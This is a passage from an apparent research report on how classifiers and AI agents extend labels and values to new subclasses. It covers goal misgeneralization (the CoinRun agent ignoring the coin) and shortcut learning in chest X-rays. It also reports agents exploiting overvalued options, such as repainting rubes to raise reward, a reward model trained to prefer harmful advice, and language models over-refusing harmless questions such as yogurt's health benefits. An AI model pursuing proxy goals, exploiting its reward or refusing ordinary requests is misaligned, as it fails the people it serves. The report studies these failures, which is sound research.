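To remove a label rather than split it, Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, propose redistributing its probability among the remaining labels, which requires neither retraining nor the original data.

### A subclass with two parents

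Most of these methods assume a tree in which every new subclass has exactly one parent. Real revisions break this rule. Lin and colleagues report that some new classes in the second version of Mapillary include pixels from several old ones. To force the classes into a tree, they made each new class's parent the old class that covered most of its pixels, and ignored the old labels on the roughly 0.3% of pixels that disagreed. They could identify those pixels only because Mapillary had relabelled the same photographs, so each had both sets of labels. Even then, adding up subclass probabilities to match the old labels did no better than training a separate output for them (31.04 against 31.05).

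An invented example shows what goes wrong without both sets of labels. Suppose a classifier has the labels "dog" and "wolf", and its operators add "wolfdog". People had previously labelled 60% of wolfdogs "dog" and 40% "wolf", so the majority rule makes "dog" the parent of "wolfdog". For an old picture of a wolfdog labelled "wolf", the network gives 50% to wolfdog, 30% to husky and 20% to grey wolf. Conditioning on "wolf" removes wolfdog and husky, because their parent is "dog", and leaves grey wolf at 100%. The network then trains on the picture as a grey wolf, although it had originally given the correct class the highest probability.

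The operators could replace the single parent with the two shares. The probability that someone would have labelled the picture "wolf" is then 0.4 × 50% + 20% = 40%, and conditioning on that label gives wolfdog and grey wolf 50% each. To estimate the shares, the operators would need to relabel a sample of old wolfdog pictures.

Those shares describe how people used the old labels, which doesn't settle whether a wolfdog should count as a dog from now on. A system that must still answer "dog" or "wolf" needs a decision about that, and so does anyone applying a rule written for dogs.

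## Whether a subclass failure is one of aim or of ability

A network that misses untreated pneumothoraces may be unable to detect a small collapsed lung, or its answers may depend on whether the X-ray shows a drain. The first problem calls for better images, features or training data, and the second for examples in which a drain doesn't predict the diagnosis. Relying on the drain is a failure of aim, where "aim" means only the rule that best describes the network's answers, since a classifier has no intentions.

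### Goal and capability misgeneralization

The distinction comes from research on agents, programs that take a series of actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the intended reward. Capability misgeneralization occurs when the agent stops doing anything sensible in a new situation.

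Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average score hardly changed, which suggests it had been hitting coins by accident.

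Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The sum for p_agent covers the rewards R the agent might be pursuing, and the sum for p_device covers fixed rules d for choosing actions. The prior η is the plausibility of each reward or rule before anyone sees the path. If the agent gets little reward but p_agent is larger than p_device, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point.

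A classifier gives only one answer per picture, so a missed pneumothorax looks the same whether the network relied on drains or couldn't detect the lung's edge. In CoinRun, by contrast, anyone can see the agent dodging enemies on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues say that failures of aim and ability are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples.

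Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to apply because it doesn't mention paths or require an internal goal. It has three conditions:

- The system is capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training from scratch.
- Without that tuning, it doesn't do the intended task.
- What it does instead amounts to doing some other task well.

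By this definition, an image classifier can have a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues mention one whose training pictures showed wolves only in snow. It labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the picture.

In an example without a neural network, a program learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that fit a customer's past choices. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit the same choices, but they lead the program to book expensive night flights. Changing two weights would correct this, so the program has the ability it needs. But no weights would make it choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that counts them.

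A classifier might mistake a papillon for a cat even though its features distinguish the two animals, because its last layer weights those features badly. This resembles a failure of aim, like the program booking night flights. If the features don't distinguish the animals, the mistake resembles a failure of ability, like the missing feature for daytime legs.

### Labels that taught the wrong answer

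A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the feedback in training was correct, so the labels need checking first. In the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked only 60% of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A network that calls a diseased joint normal may be giving the answer it was trained to give. Alignment researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the training objective doesn't match what the developers want.

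Shah and colleagues met the same difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting, but its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, and one developer guessed that the raters had disagreed about answers to harmful questions. Shah and colleagues therefore left open whether the model had misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that flawed feedback and misgeneralization can also occur together. To separate their effects on the limb X-rays, researchers would have to correct the labels, retrain the network and see how much of the gap remained.

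### Errors that follow another rule

If the labels are sound, researchers can check whether a different rule predicts the errors. Almost any failure fits some rule after the fact, so a rule is useful only if it is based on something other than difficulty and predicts errors that nobody has looked at yet. For example, describing a network that misses subtle fractures as a competent detector of obvious ones adds nothing to saying that subtle fractures are hard.

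Accuracy below chance is one sign that a classifier has learned a rule other than the intended one. A network that could not tell dogs from cats would be right about half the time. Liang and Zou's classifier, trained on cats indoors and dogs by the water, correctly labelled only 24% of dogs near shelves, although a general bias towards "cat" could produce the same figure.

Removing the suspected cue is a stronger test. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds, with 95% of the birds over the matching background. Accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when the researchers put the same kinds of bird on plain grey. For a network trained only on matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Since these gains required no retraining, the networks could already recognise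 the birds.

Nobody appears to have tested networks on the same X-rays with the drains edited out, but there is indirect evidence that drains affect the answers. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other. After the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the difference was no longer significant. This is what we would expect if the networks relied on drains and drains were more common in patients of one sex. It would be an odd coincidence if the networks' only problem were that small pneumothoraces are hard to see.

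Yet drains don't fully determine the answers. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached probes to successive layers of MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. In the late layers, average confidence in a pneumothorax was between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients who had one, with or without a drain. For patients without a pneumothorax, it stayed below 0.25, though it was higher if they had a drain. A network that detected only drains would have given high scores to patients with drains and low scores to those without, whether or not they had a pneumothorax.

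Counts in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) lead to the same conclusion. Chest tubes appeared in 74% of the dataset's X-rays with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. A program that flagged only tubes would therefore have an AUC of about 0.81. Linear probes on the study's eight pretrained networks reached between 0.87 and 0.96, so the networks' features must have contained other signs of the disease.

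### Retraining the last layer

Another test is to retrain the last layer on labelled examples of the failing subclass and see whether accuracy recovers, as it partly did when Santurkar and colleagues tried this on BREEDS. This test follows from Shah and colleagues' first condition, that quick tuning would make the system do the intended task.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layers of 40 networks to detect pneumothorax, using the X-ray collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the drain problem. The gains were smaller and less consistent than on their other datasets, and many networks hardly improved. This seems to favour ability as the explanation, but the test was weak. The researchers had drain labels only for patients with a pneumothorax, so they had no known examples of a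 drain without the disease. The retraining data also included 300 pneumothorax cases with drains and 204 without, so the new last layer could still rely on drains.

Li and colleagues' probes did little better than chance on small pneumothoraces without a tube. These take up very little of the image, so they may be too faint for the features to capture. However, the probes were trained on data in which most patients with a pneumothorax had a tube, so they may have relied on the tube instead. A probe trained only on pneumothoraces without a tube and on healthy patients would show more clearly whether the features contain the information needed to detect them.

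A failure of aim may cause a failure of ability. *Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical account in which ordinary training learns the intended features well only if they are much less noisy than the misleading ones. A drain is easy to see, while a small pneumothorax is faint and its labels are less reliable. If a network can lower its loss by detecting drains, training does less to develop features for the lung's edge. The network would then be unable to do the intended task, and retraining the last layer afterwards would not supply the missing features.

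*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap in agents that choose their own targets. Judging whether a target is reachable is an ability, and an agent that does it better also chooses better targets. A single improvement can therefore reduce failures of both aim and ability.

### What recovery after retraining shows

Retraining the last layer uses labels from the new subclass. If it restores accuracy, the features contained enough information to separate papillons from cats, but this doesn't show that the old last layer was following some other rule. If the features also separate papillons from other dogs, retraining the last layer with every papillon labelled "cat" would raise accuracy on those false labels too, but that wouldn't show that the original aim was to classify papillons as cats.

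A new last layer, like any probe, can also succeed by using information that the network didn't learn from its training labels. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a ResNet-50 whose features had been trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they trained the features on Waterbirds first. Most of the "recovered" ability on that benchmark was present before the network was trained on the water bird and land bird labels. The BREEDS networks had no pretraining, so the matching control would be a new last layer on the features of an untrained network.

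Changing a classifier's threshold can also raise worst-group accuracy. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) retrained the last layer of a classifier for the ISIC skin-lesion dataset, in which only benign lesions have coloured patches.

| Lesions | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
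| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Average of these two | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| Malignant, patch added by the researchers | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Results on malignant lesions without a patch improved by 21 points, but results on benign ones fell by 17. So the network mostly became more likely to classify lesions without patches as malignant. This is unsurprising, since its original training data had over seven benign lesions for each malignant one and the retraining data had equal numbers. The improvement on lesions with patches was much larger, but Le and colleagues found that the retrained network still sometimes responded to the patches, partly because some features reacted to both patch and lesion. They warn that the heat maps behind this finding may be inaccurate.

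Evidence that a subclass failure is one of aim is stronger when researchers track what retraining changes. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), retraining improved accuracy by sharply reducing the weight on the part of the network that detected the misleading cue.

When retraining the last layer fails to recover a subclass, the cause is also ambiguous. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this retraining worked poorly when a very simple cue matched the label perfectly and the intended feature was complex. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that strong misleading cues can make a network lose information in its middle layers, so the last layer's features may lack information that an earlier layer still has.

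### Four cases

The table applies these tests to failures described earlier in the report. Much of the evidence on drains comes from networks other than the one in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem, so the verdict on drains is about a kind of failure rather than one network.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax without a drain | Aim and ability | Drains raise the score, and balancing them removes a gap between the sexes. But retraining the last layer helps little, and small untreated cases are hard to detect. |
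| Subtle hip fractures | Ability, made worse by the threshold | Nobody has found a misleading cue or a fault in the labels. The network finds nearly all of these fractures only when it also flags half of the healthy hips. |
| Degenerative joint disease | Undecided until someone corrects the labels | The original labels called four in ten cases normal, so the network may be giving the answer it was taught. |
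| New subclasses in BREEDS | Mixed | Retraining the last layer recovers more than half of the loss but not all of it. Nobody has identified one rule that the errors follow. |

The conclusion about subtle fractures rests on only 38 examples, of which the network missed about four. Other systems have detected pneumothoraces without chest drains well, so image classifiers can do that task. Nobody has shown the same for the fractures this network missed, and a radiologist may need a different kind of scan to see some of them.

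The BREEDS results don't fully meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Their third condition requires that the network be doing some other task well, but the candidate task, "labels bears correctly if they resemble sloth bears", nearly restates the result. The networks may rely on snow, fur colour or body shape, with a different cue for each superclass. Testing this would require edited pictures, such as polar bears on grass.

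### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the term "misgeneralization" misleading because it covers two different problems. If developers reward an AI system for making people happy, it might acquire a concept of happiness that matches theirs in ordinary cases but also includes people kept permanently on drugs. Or it might not pursue any concept of happiness, only a mixture of other things that happened to make people happy during training. Soares thinks the term fits the second case especially badly. The humans who invented condoms had never been pursuing a concept of reproductive fitness, so they weren't extending one in the wrong way.

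His distinction is useful for classifiers. A network that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers and rejects Dalmatians has something like the right concept, but too narrow a version of it. A network that detects chest drains instead of pneumothorax has no concept of pneumothorax to broaden. Training on more varied dogs would probably help the first network, but training on more varied pneumothoraces would do little for the second if all of them had drains.

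One reply is that "misgeneralization" only means that a system's behaviour differs from what its developers had in mind, just as a programmer says that software "behaved incorrectly". On this view, the term doesn't imply that the system once had the right concept. Some people who accept this still dislike the word because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalize from the training data. One proposed substitute is "malgeneralization". Another reply concerns the drugged people in Soares's example. If the reward function would score that outcome highly, the system is doing well on its training objective, so the fault is misspecification and the definitions of goal misgeneralization don't apply.

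### Whether the training data settled the answer

A deeper objection is that the training data often fit several rules equally well, so a system that follows one of them has made no mistake of aim or ability. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems, and nothing in its training distinguished those two goals.

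Similarly, photographs of poodles and terriers can't by themselves make it wrong to reject a Dalmatian. But the developers chose the label "dog", which ordinarily includes Dalmatians, and they can judge the network by that meaning even though the pictures didn't convey it. This reply works well for Dalmatians and untreated pneumothoraces, but less well for acorns, which BREEDS counts as fruit, or for a worn joint that one radiologist would call abnormal and another wouldn't mention. Where people haven't settled what the label covers, I think the objection is correct that neither verdict applies, because the network has no intended answer to miss.

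*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes more exactly when training leaves room for the wrong rule. It compares the true goal with a proxy, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. A situation is distinguishing if some behaviour that is ideal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. Such situations are rarer in training than in use. Suppose training stops within ε of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share of distinguishing situations in training is no greater than ε, a system that pursues only the proxy can reach that score.

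The X-rays show how small α can be. Of the 11,218 images that Izmailov and colleagues used for validation, 204 (1.8%) showed a pneumothorax without a drain. If no healthy patient had a drain, a classifier that flagged only drains would be right on the other 98.2%, so a developer who required only 98% accuracy could not rule it out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the situations where a system's score falls furthest short of the best achievable score, a gap they call regret. In their experiments, such methods misgeneralized less often than standard training but still sometimes failed. Regret can also be used to separate failures of aim from failures of ability in classifiers. An inherently hard subclass has a high loss, so group DRO gives it more weight, but it has little regret, whereas a neglected subclass has high loss and high regret. To measure regret, developers would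 need to estimate the best achievable accuracy, for instance by training a separate network on many well-labelled examples of the subclass.

The method assumes that developers can give reliable feedback in distinguishing situations once they find them. They usually can for an untreated pneumothorax, because specialists can examine the patient again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work should also handle cases where the true goal is underspecified, as it is for a wolfdog when the only labels are "dog" and "wolf".

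## How a value attached to a coarse concept reaches new subclasses

An agent that has learned to protect dogs must respond to a wolfdog in some way, even if nobody has decided whether wolfdogs count as dogs. Alignment researchers described a general version of this problem nearly a decade before BREEDS.

### Ontological crises and model splintering

An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc says an agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its old goal is no longer well defined. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so if the agent switches to a quantum model, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

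De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and look up its value there. If U gives the value of each old state and φ is the translation, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When φ spreads a new state over several old ones, its value is the weighted average of their values. He chose φ so that each model could reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

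De Blanc tested this on an agent that believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end, when the corridor actually had five. The translation matched each end of the new corridor with the corresponding end of the old one, and split the new middle position equally between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and everything else stayed at 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had valued the second position instead, the new middle position would have received a value of about 0.5, although nobody had decided it was worth half as much. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

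Stuart Armstrong's term model splintering covers smaller changes too. When a value stops being well defined because its concepts have broken down, he calls it value splintering. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about a factory that sorts "rubes" from "bleggs". Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each rube, and its first model of the world records only colour. Once it can also observe texture, shape and glow, its reward could become

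value = α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every version of this formula gives 1 to a rube and 0 to a blegg, so we can't tell from ordinary rubes and bleggs which version is right. A furred red cube that doesn't glow gets 1 if all the weight is on colour, 0 if it is all on texture, and 0.75 if the weights are equal. The value has splintered because several natural ways of extending it now give different results.

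A finer model causes splintering when its new subclasses separate features that used to occur together. If the robot learns to tell two shades of red apart but both shades occur only on smooth, dark cubes, all the formulas still agree, so no splintering occurs.

One objection is that a classifier can fail on a new subclass without any change in its model. For example, a network trained on black cats and white dogs may mislabel a white cat while using the same features as before. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places failures with and without a change in the model on one continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in the basic description of the world.

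### Three ways to attach a value

What a new subclass receives depends on the part of the system that carries the value.

An agent could value whatever its classifier labels "dog". A dog of a new breed then receives full value if the classifier labels it "dog" and none if it doesn't. With the ResNet-50 that scored 58.2% on unseen subclasses in Living-17, about 42% of pictures of those subclasses would get the value meant for another class. Improving the classifier would correct this without changing the value. But the value also depends on the list of labels. If the operators add a separate "Dalmatian" label and "dog" comes to mean only the other breeds, Dalmatians lose their value even if the classifier recognises every one.

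The value could instead depend directly on the features, as it does in many reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to score higher. These models calculate the score from the features as a classifier's last layer does. A new subclass then gets value in proportion to the valued features it has.

Finally, the agent could attach the value to a name or description, such as "protect dogs", and interpret it in each case. The agent would then give a new breed full value if it understands that the breed is a kind of dog. The interpretation can improve as the agent learns more, but it can also change when the word's meaning drifts or someone persuades the agent to accept a different reading.

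In an invented example, a familiar dog has a value of 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from a feature common to most dogs and 0.4 from features of its breed. The classifier uses the same score and labels anything above 0.5 a dog.

| Animal | Value through the label | Value through the features | Value through the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle (familiar) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dalmatian (new, with the common feature) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
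| New breed that almost lacks the common feature | 0 | close to 0 | 1.0 if the agent knows it is a dog |

A value of 0.6 is enough for the classifier to classify the Dalmatian as a dog, but it can affect an agent's choices. Three Dalmatians are worth 1.8 and two poodles 2.0, so an agent that could save only one group would save the poodles. Checking whether the agent recognises Dalmatians as dogs would not reveal this.

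The discount resembles people's caution about extending a property to atypical members of a category, but developers who wrote "dogs" probably meant all dogs equally. The size of the discount would depend on how much more weight training gave to common features than to rarer ones. If the common feature supplied 0.9 of the value, Dalmatians would lose little of it, but a breed without that feature would get almost none.

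### Hate speech against unfamiliar targets

Training a detector on hate against some groups and testing it on hate against others is one of the closest available equivalents of BREEDS for an evaluative label. The label "hateful" expresses a judgment as well as a description, unlike a neutral label such as "dog".

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022), Yoder, Ng and colleagues ran this test with ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, and white people. They drew each group's hateful examples equally from four collections of online comments so that differences between the collections wouldn't distort the comparison. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on each group's data and tested it on the others. F1 often fell from over 70% on the group it was trained on to under 40% on another.

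The detectors transferred better within a demographic category, such as race or religion, than between categories. Vocabulary is probably part of the reason. "Terrorist" was among the words most typical of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. A detector that relies on such words has learned the features of particular subclasses, like the 0.4 in the toy example. The training sets also ranged in size from 1,816 comments for Christians to 27,960 for women, though Yoder and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

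Real comments about different groups differ in many ways besides the group they mention. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) removes those differences by using the same sentence templates for seven groups and changing only the group's name. Each group has 421 test sentences, some hateful and some not. The table shows accuracy for two versions of the language model BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and for Perspective, a commercial moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit.

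| Group named | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |
| Trans, gay and Black people, and Muslims | 69.1–73.9% | 69.4–74.3% | 79.6–80.8% |

The two BERT models had the same design but performed poorly on different groups, so the training data must account for much of the problem. Perspective treated the groups almost equally, yet it labelled nearly half of the positive statements about them as hateful. It correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that negate hate, such as one stating that no member of a group deserves to die. A classifier can therefore extend a value evenly to every subclass even when that value is wrong. Röttger and colleagues ran these tests in late 2020 and early 2021, so the figures are weak evidence about current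 systems.

### Safety training on one kind of harm

The same kind of test is possible with language models that must refuse harmful requests. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful and trained it further on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones with suitable answers. The harmful requests covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, but in the narrow versions all 500 concerned either harassment or illegal acts.

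The researchers then tested each narrow model on a kind of harm they had filtered out of its training data. A second language model wrote the training answers by following one of four short ethical texts. The "subordinate" text told the model to defer to human authority. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the trained models helped with.

| Ethical text | Chemical and biological: broad training | Chemical and biological: harassment only | Misinformation: broad training | Misinformation: illegal acts only |
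|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Duty-based ethics | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialism | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

Before safety training, the model helped with 97.6% of the chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of the misinformation requests. Training on harassment alone achieved 60 to 78% of the reduction that broad training did, and training on illegal acts achieved 78 to 93%. On chemical and biological requests, models trained on illegal acts did about as well as broadly trained models. But such requests had not been filtered out of their training data, and the two categories overlap, since one test request asked where to buy party drugs.

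Refusal largely carried over to unfamiliar harms but was weaker there, and performance on familiar harms was a poor guide to how much weaker. The consequentialist text gave the worst result on chemical and biological requests after broad training and the best after narrow training, though the category has only 42 test requests. A low harm rate could also mean that a model has become more likely to refuse any request, rather than that it has extended its concept of harm.

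Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that the training reaches so widely because a language model learns many characters in pretraining and later training selects one of them. Models trained on consequentialist answers to narrow requests also agreed more with consequentialist statements on other subjects, which supports this explanation. If so, the training may have attached refusal to a whole character instead of to harassment. Pretraining also raises the coverage problem seen in BREEDS, because the model had very probably read about weapons and people refusing to help make them.

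A model can be much less safe on kinds of harm that are rare in its training data, even if they are not absent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Physical harm made up 12.2% of the training data, and the model gave harmful responses to 8.3% of test requests in that category. For categories that each made up less than 5% of the data, the figure was 29.7%. The paper's method of training in stages reduced the rates to 1.9% for physical harm and 7.5% for the rarer categories, which was still nearly four times as high.

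### A preference that spreads too far

A value can also spread further than the training examples seem to justify. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model built on Meta's Llama on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair had a sound answer and a harmful one, and the harmful one was marked as better. For comparison, they trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The table shows how often each version preferred harmful advice.

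| Test questions | Before | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22.2% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight advice fields | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The reversed preference extended to every other advice field but was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. This would make sense if the value depends on features common to bad advice in any field. The original reward model had been trained on 26 million pairs and probably already had such features, so 1,000 examples were enough to reverse the preference. Yoder and colleagues' detectors had much less to build on, which may be why they transferred poorly.

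In this kind of reward model, the score depends on the angle between an answer's features and a fixed list of weights. Puri and Prakash found that training hardly changed these weights but moved the features, so that harmful answers pointed closer to the rewarded direction than sound ones. Developers who checked only the weights would have seen almost nothing wrong. Training also reduced the angle between sound and harmful answers from 27.6 degrees to 3.5. The angle shrank by a similar amount in the version trained for politeness, which mostly kept its preference for sound advice, so the smaller angle alone doesn't explain the reversal.

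### Values given as written rules

Moderation programs typically score unevenly across kinds of harm, as Llama Guard 3 does. In the tests for *Poly-Guard* (2025), the standard deviation of F1 across categories was generally above 10%. Developers can describe the forbidden content in words instead of training on every category, which comes closest to attaching the value to a name.

*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a moderation model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text or image, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Its training data pair the same text with different questions. For instance, a message that encourages arson gets "yes" for violence and "no" for a neighbouring category, so the model can't succeed by detecting harm in general. The model achieved an F1 score of 91.3% on 52 categories from a separately designed list. Some were new and others were variations on the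 training categories, so the score doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar harms alone.

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Roblox's moderation model also did well on outside tests that included harms its training didn't explicitly cover, scoring between 69.9% and 86.4% on four of them. Some other moderation models scored below 30% F1 on Roblox's detailed list of harms.

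A model that receives a written rule may still not follow it. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies, from one that allows everything (L1) to one that forbids even a kiss (L5). They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5 under one policy and tested it under all five, supplying the policy's text each time. The table gives accuracy for L1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other four policies.

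| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Labelled examples under L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labelled examples under L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Labelled examples under L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |

The L1 result is unsurprising, since every training example had the answer "safe". Training under L5 raised the score on L5 by 14 points but lowered it on L1 and L2. F1 tends to be lower where unsafe images are rare, so scores can be compared fairly within a column but not directly across columns. Piao and colleagues' own method averaged 49.4% across the five policies, barely above the untrained model's 48.7%.

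*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tries to make models base their answers on the policy by training them on 1,908 pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it, so the image alone doesn't determine the answer. This is sensible because a model can otherwise seem to follow a description while relying on features that usually accompanied it.

### When there is no answer key

In BREEDS, the coarse label settles how to classify a new subclass. A Dalmatian is a dog, so a classifier that rejects one is wrong. But a value attached to a coarse concept may not settle whether it applies to a new subclass, because people can agree about the concept for different reasons.

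Suppose two residents support a rule that welcomes dogs in the town park. One wants people to be able to bring their companions, and the other thinks dogs are harmless. Every dog in town is both a companion and harmless, so they never disagree about which dogs to allow. Then someone brings a wolfdog that is a companion but bites. More ordinary dogs wouldn't show which resident had the correct version of the rule, just as more rubes wouldn't show whether colour or texture mattered.

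Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck, a test for hate speech detection, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and one person they interviewed called that a value judgment. They also removed sentences on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. This made the test reliable but limited it to cases with an accepted answer.

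Some theorists argue that hate against groups with more social power, such as men or white people, differs fundamentally from hate against marginalised groups. Yoder and colleagues removed it from seven datasets to see whether detectors would improve. The detectors improved significantly on two, but removing hate against other groups of similar frequency also helped on two. They conclude that the language isn't different enough to confuse a detector. This doesn't show whether a moderation rule should treat the two kinds of hate alike, which depends on the rule's purpose.

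Armstrong separates preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined even for the people who hold them. Asking more questions helps with the first kind, but answers about the second may conflict or depend on how someone asks, so a system needs a way to resolve the ambiguity. The physical sciences have similar cases, and he points out that the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold, neither of which is a mistake.

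### Agents that seek out the errors

Unlike a classifier, which labels whatever pictures it receives, an agent can change what it encounters. Suppose one option in 10,000 is badly overvalued. A classifier given options at random would rarely be affected, but an agent that compared 100,000 options would find about ten overvalued ones and would probably pick one of them.

In the toy example, a cross between a poodle and a terrier might have the full features of both breeds and a value of 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4. An agent that bred dogs to maximise this value would prefer the cross to any dog it had learned from. Armstrong's factory allows a stranger result. One reward that fits all ordinary rubes and bleggs is

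value = cube + 0.5 · smooth + 0.5 · dark − red

An ordinary rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. A blue one would score 2, so a robot with this reward and some blue paint could double its score by repainting the rubes. The wrong weight on colour did no harm while the features occurred together. This is one way goal misgeneralization can get worse as an agent becomes more capable.

A milder version occurs in language models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes models that were trained with a reward for harmlessness and refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training scored these refusals well, while a separate one penalised them. The first model's misjudgment of harmless questions would have mattered little if it had only been sorting existing answers, but training on its scores made the language models refuse such questions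 regularly.

Armstrong suggests that when concepts splinter, an agent should generate several possible extensions of its value, then ask people or act more cautiously where the extensions disagree. A cautious agent could judge each action by the lowest value any extension gives it. Suppose one extension values Dalmatians at 1 and another at 0. Harming a Dalmatian then scores −1 and helping one scores 0, so the agent would avoid harming Dalmatians but have no reason to help them. That may be acceptable briefly, while people decide, but it would be a poor permanent policy towards a subclass that deserved the full value.

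### Whether capable models will work out what people meant

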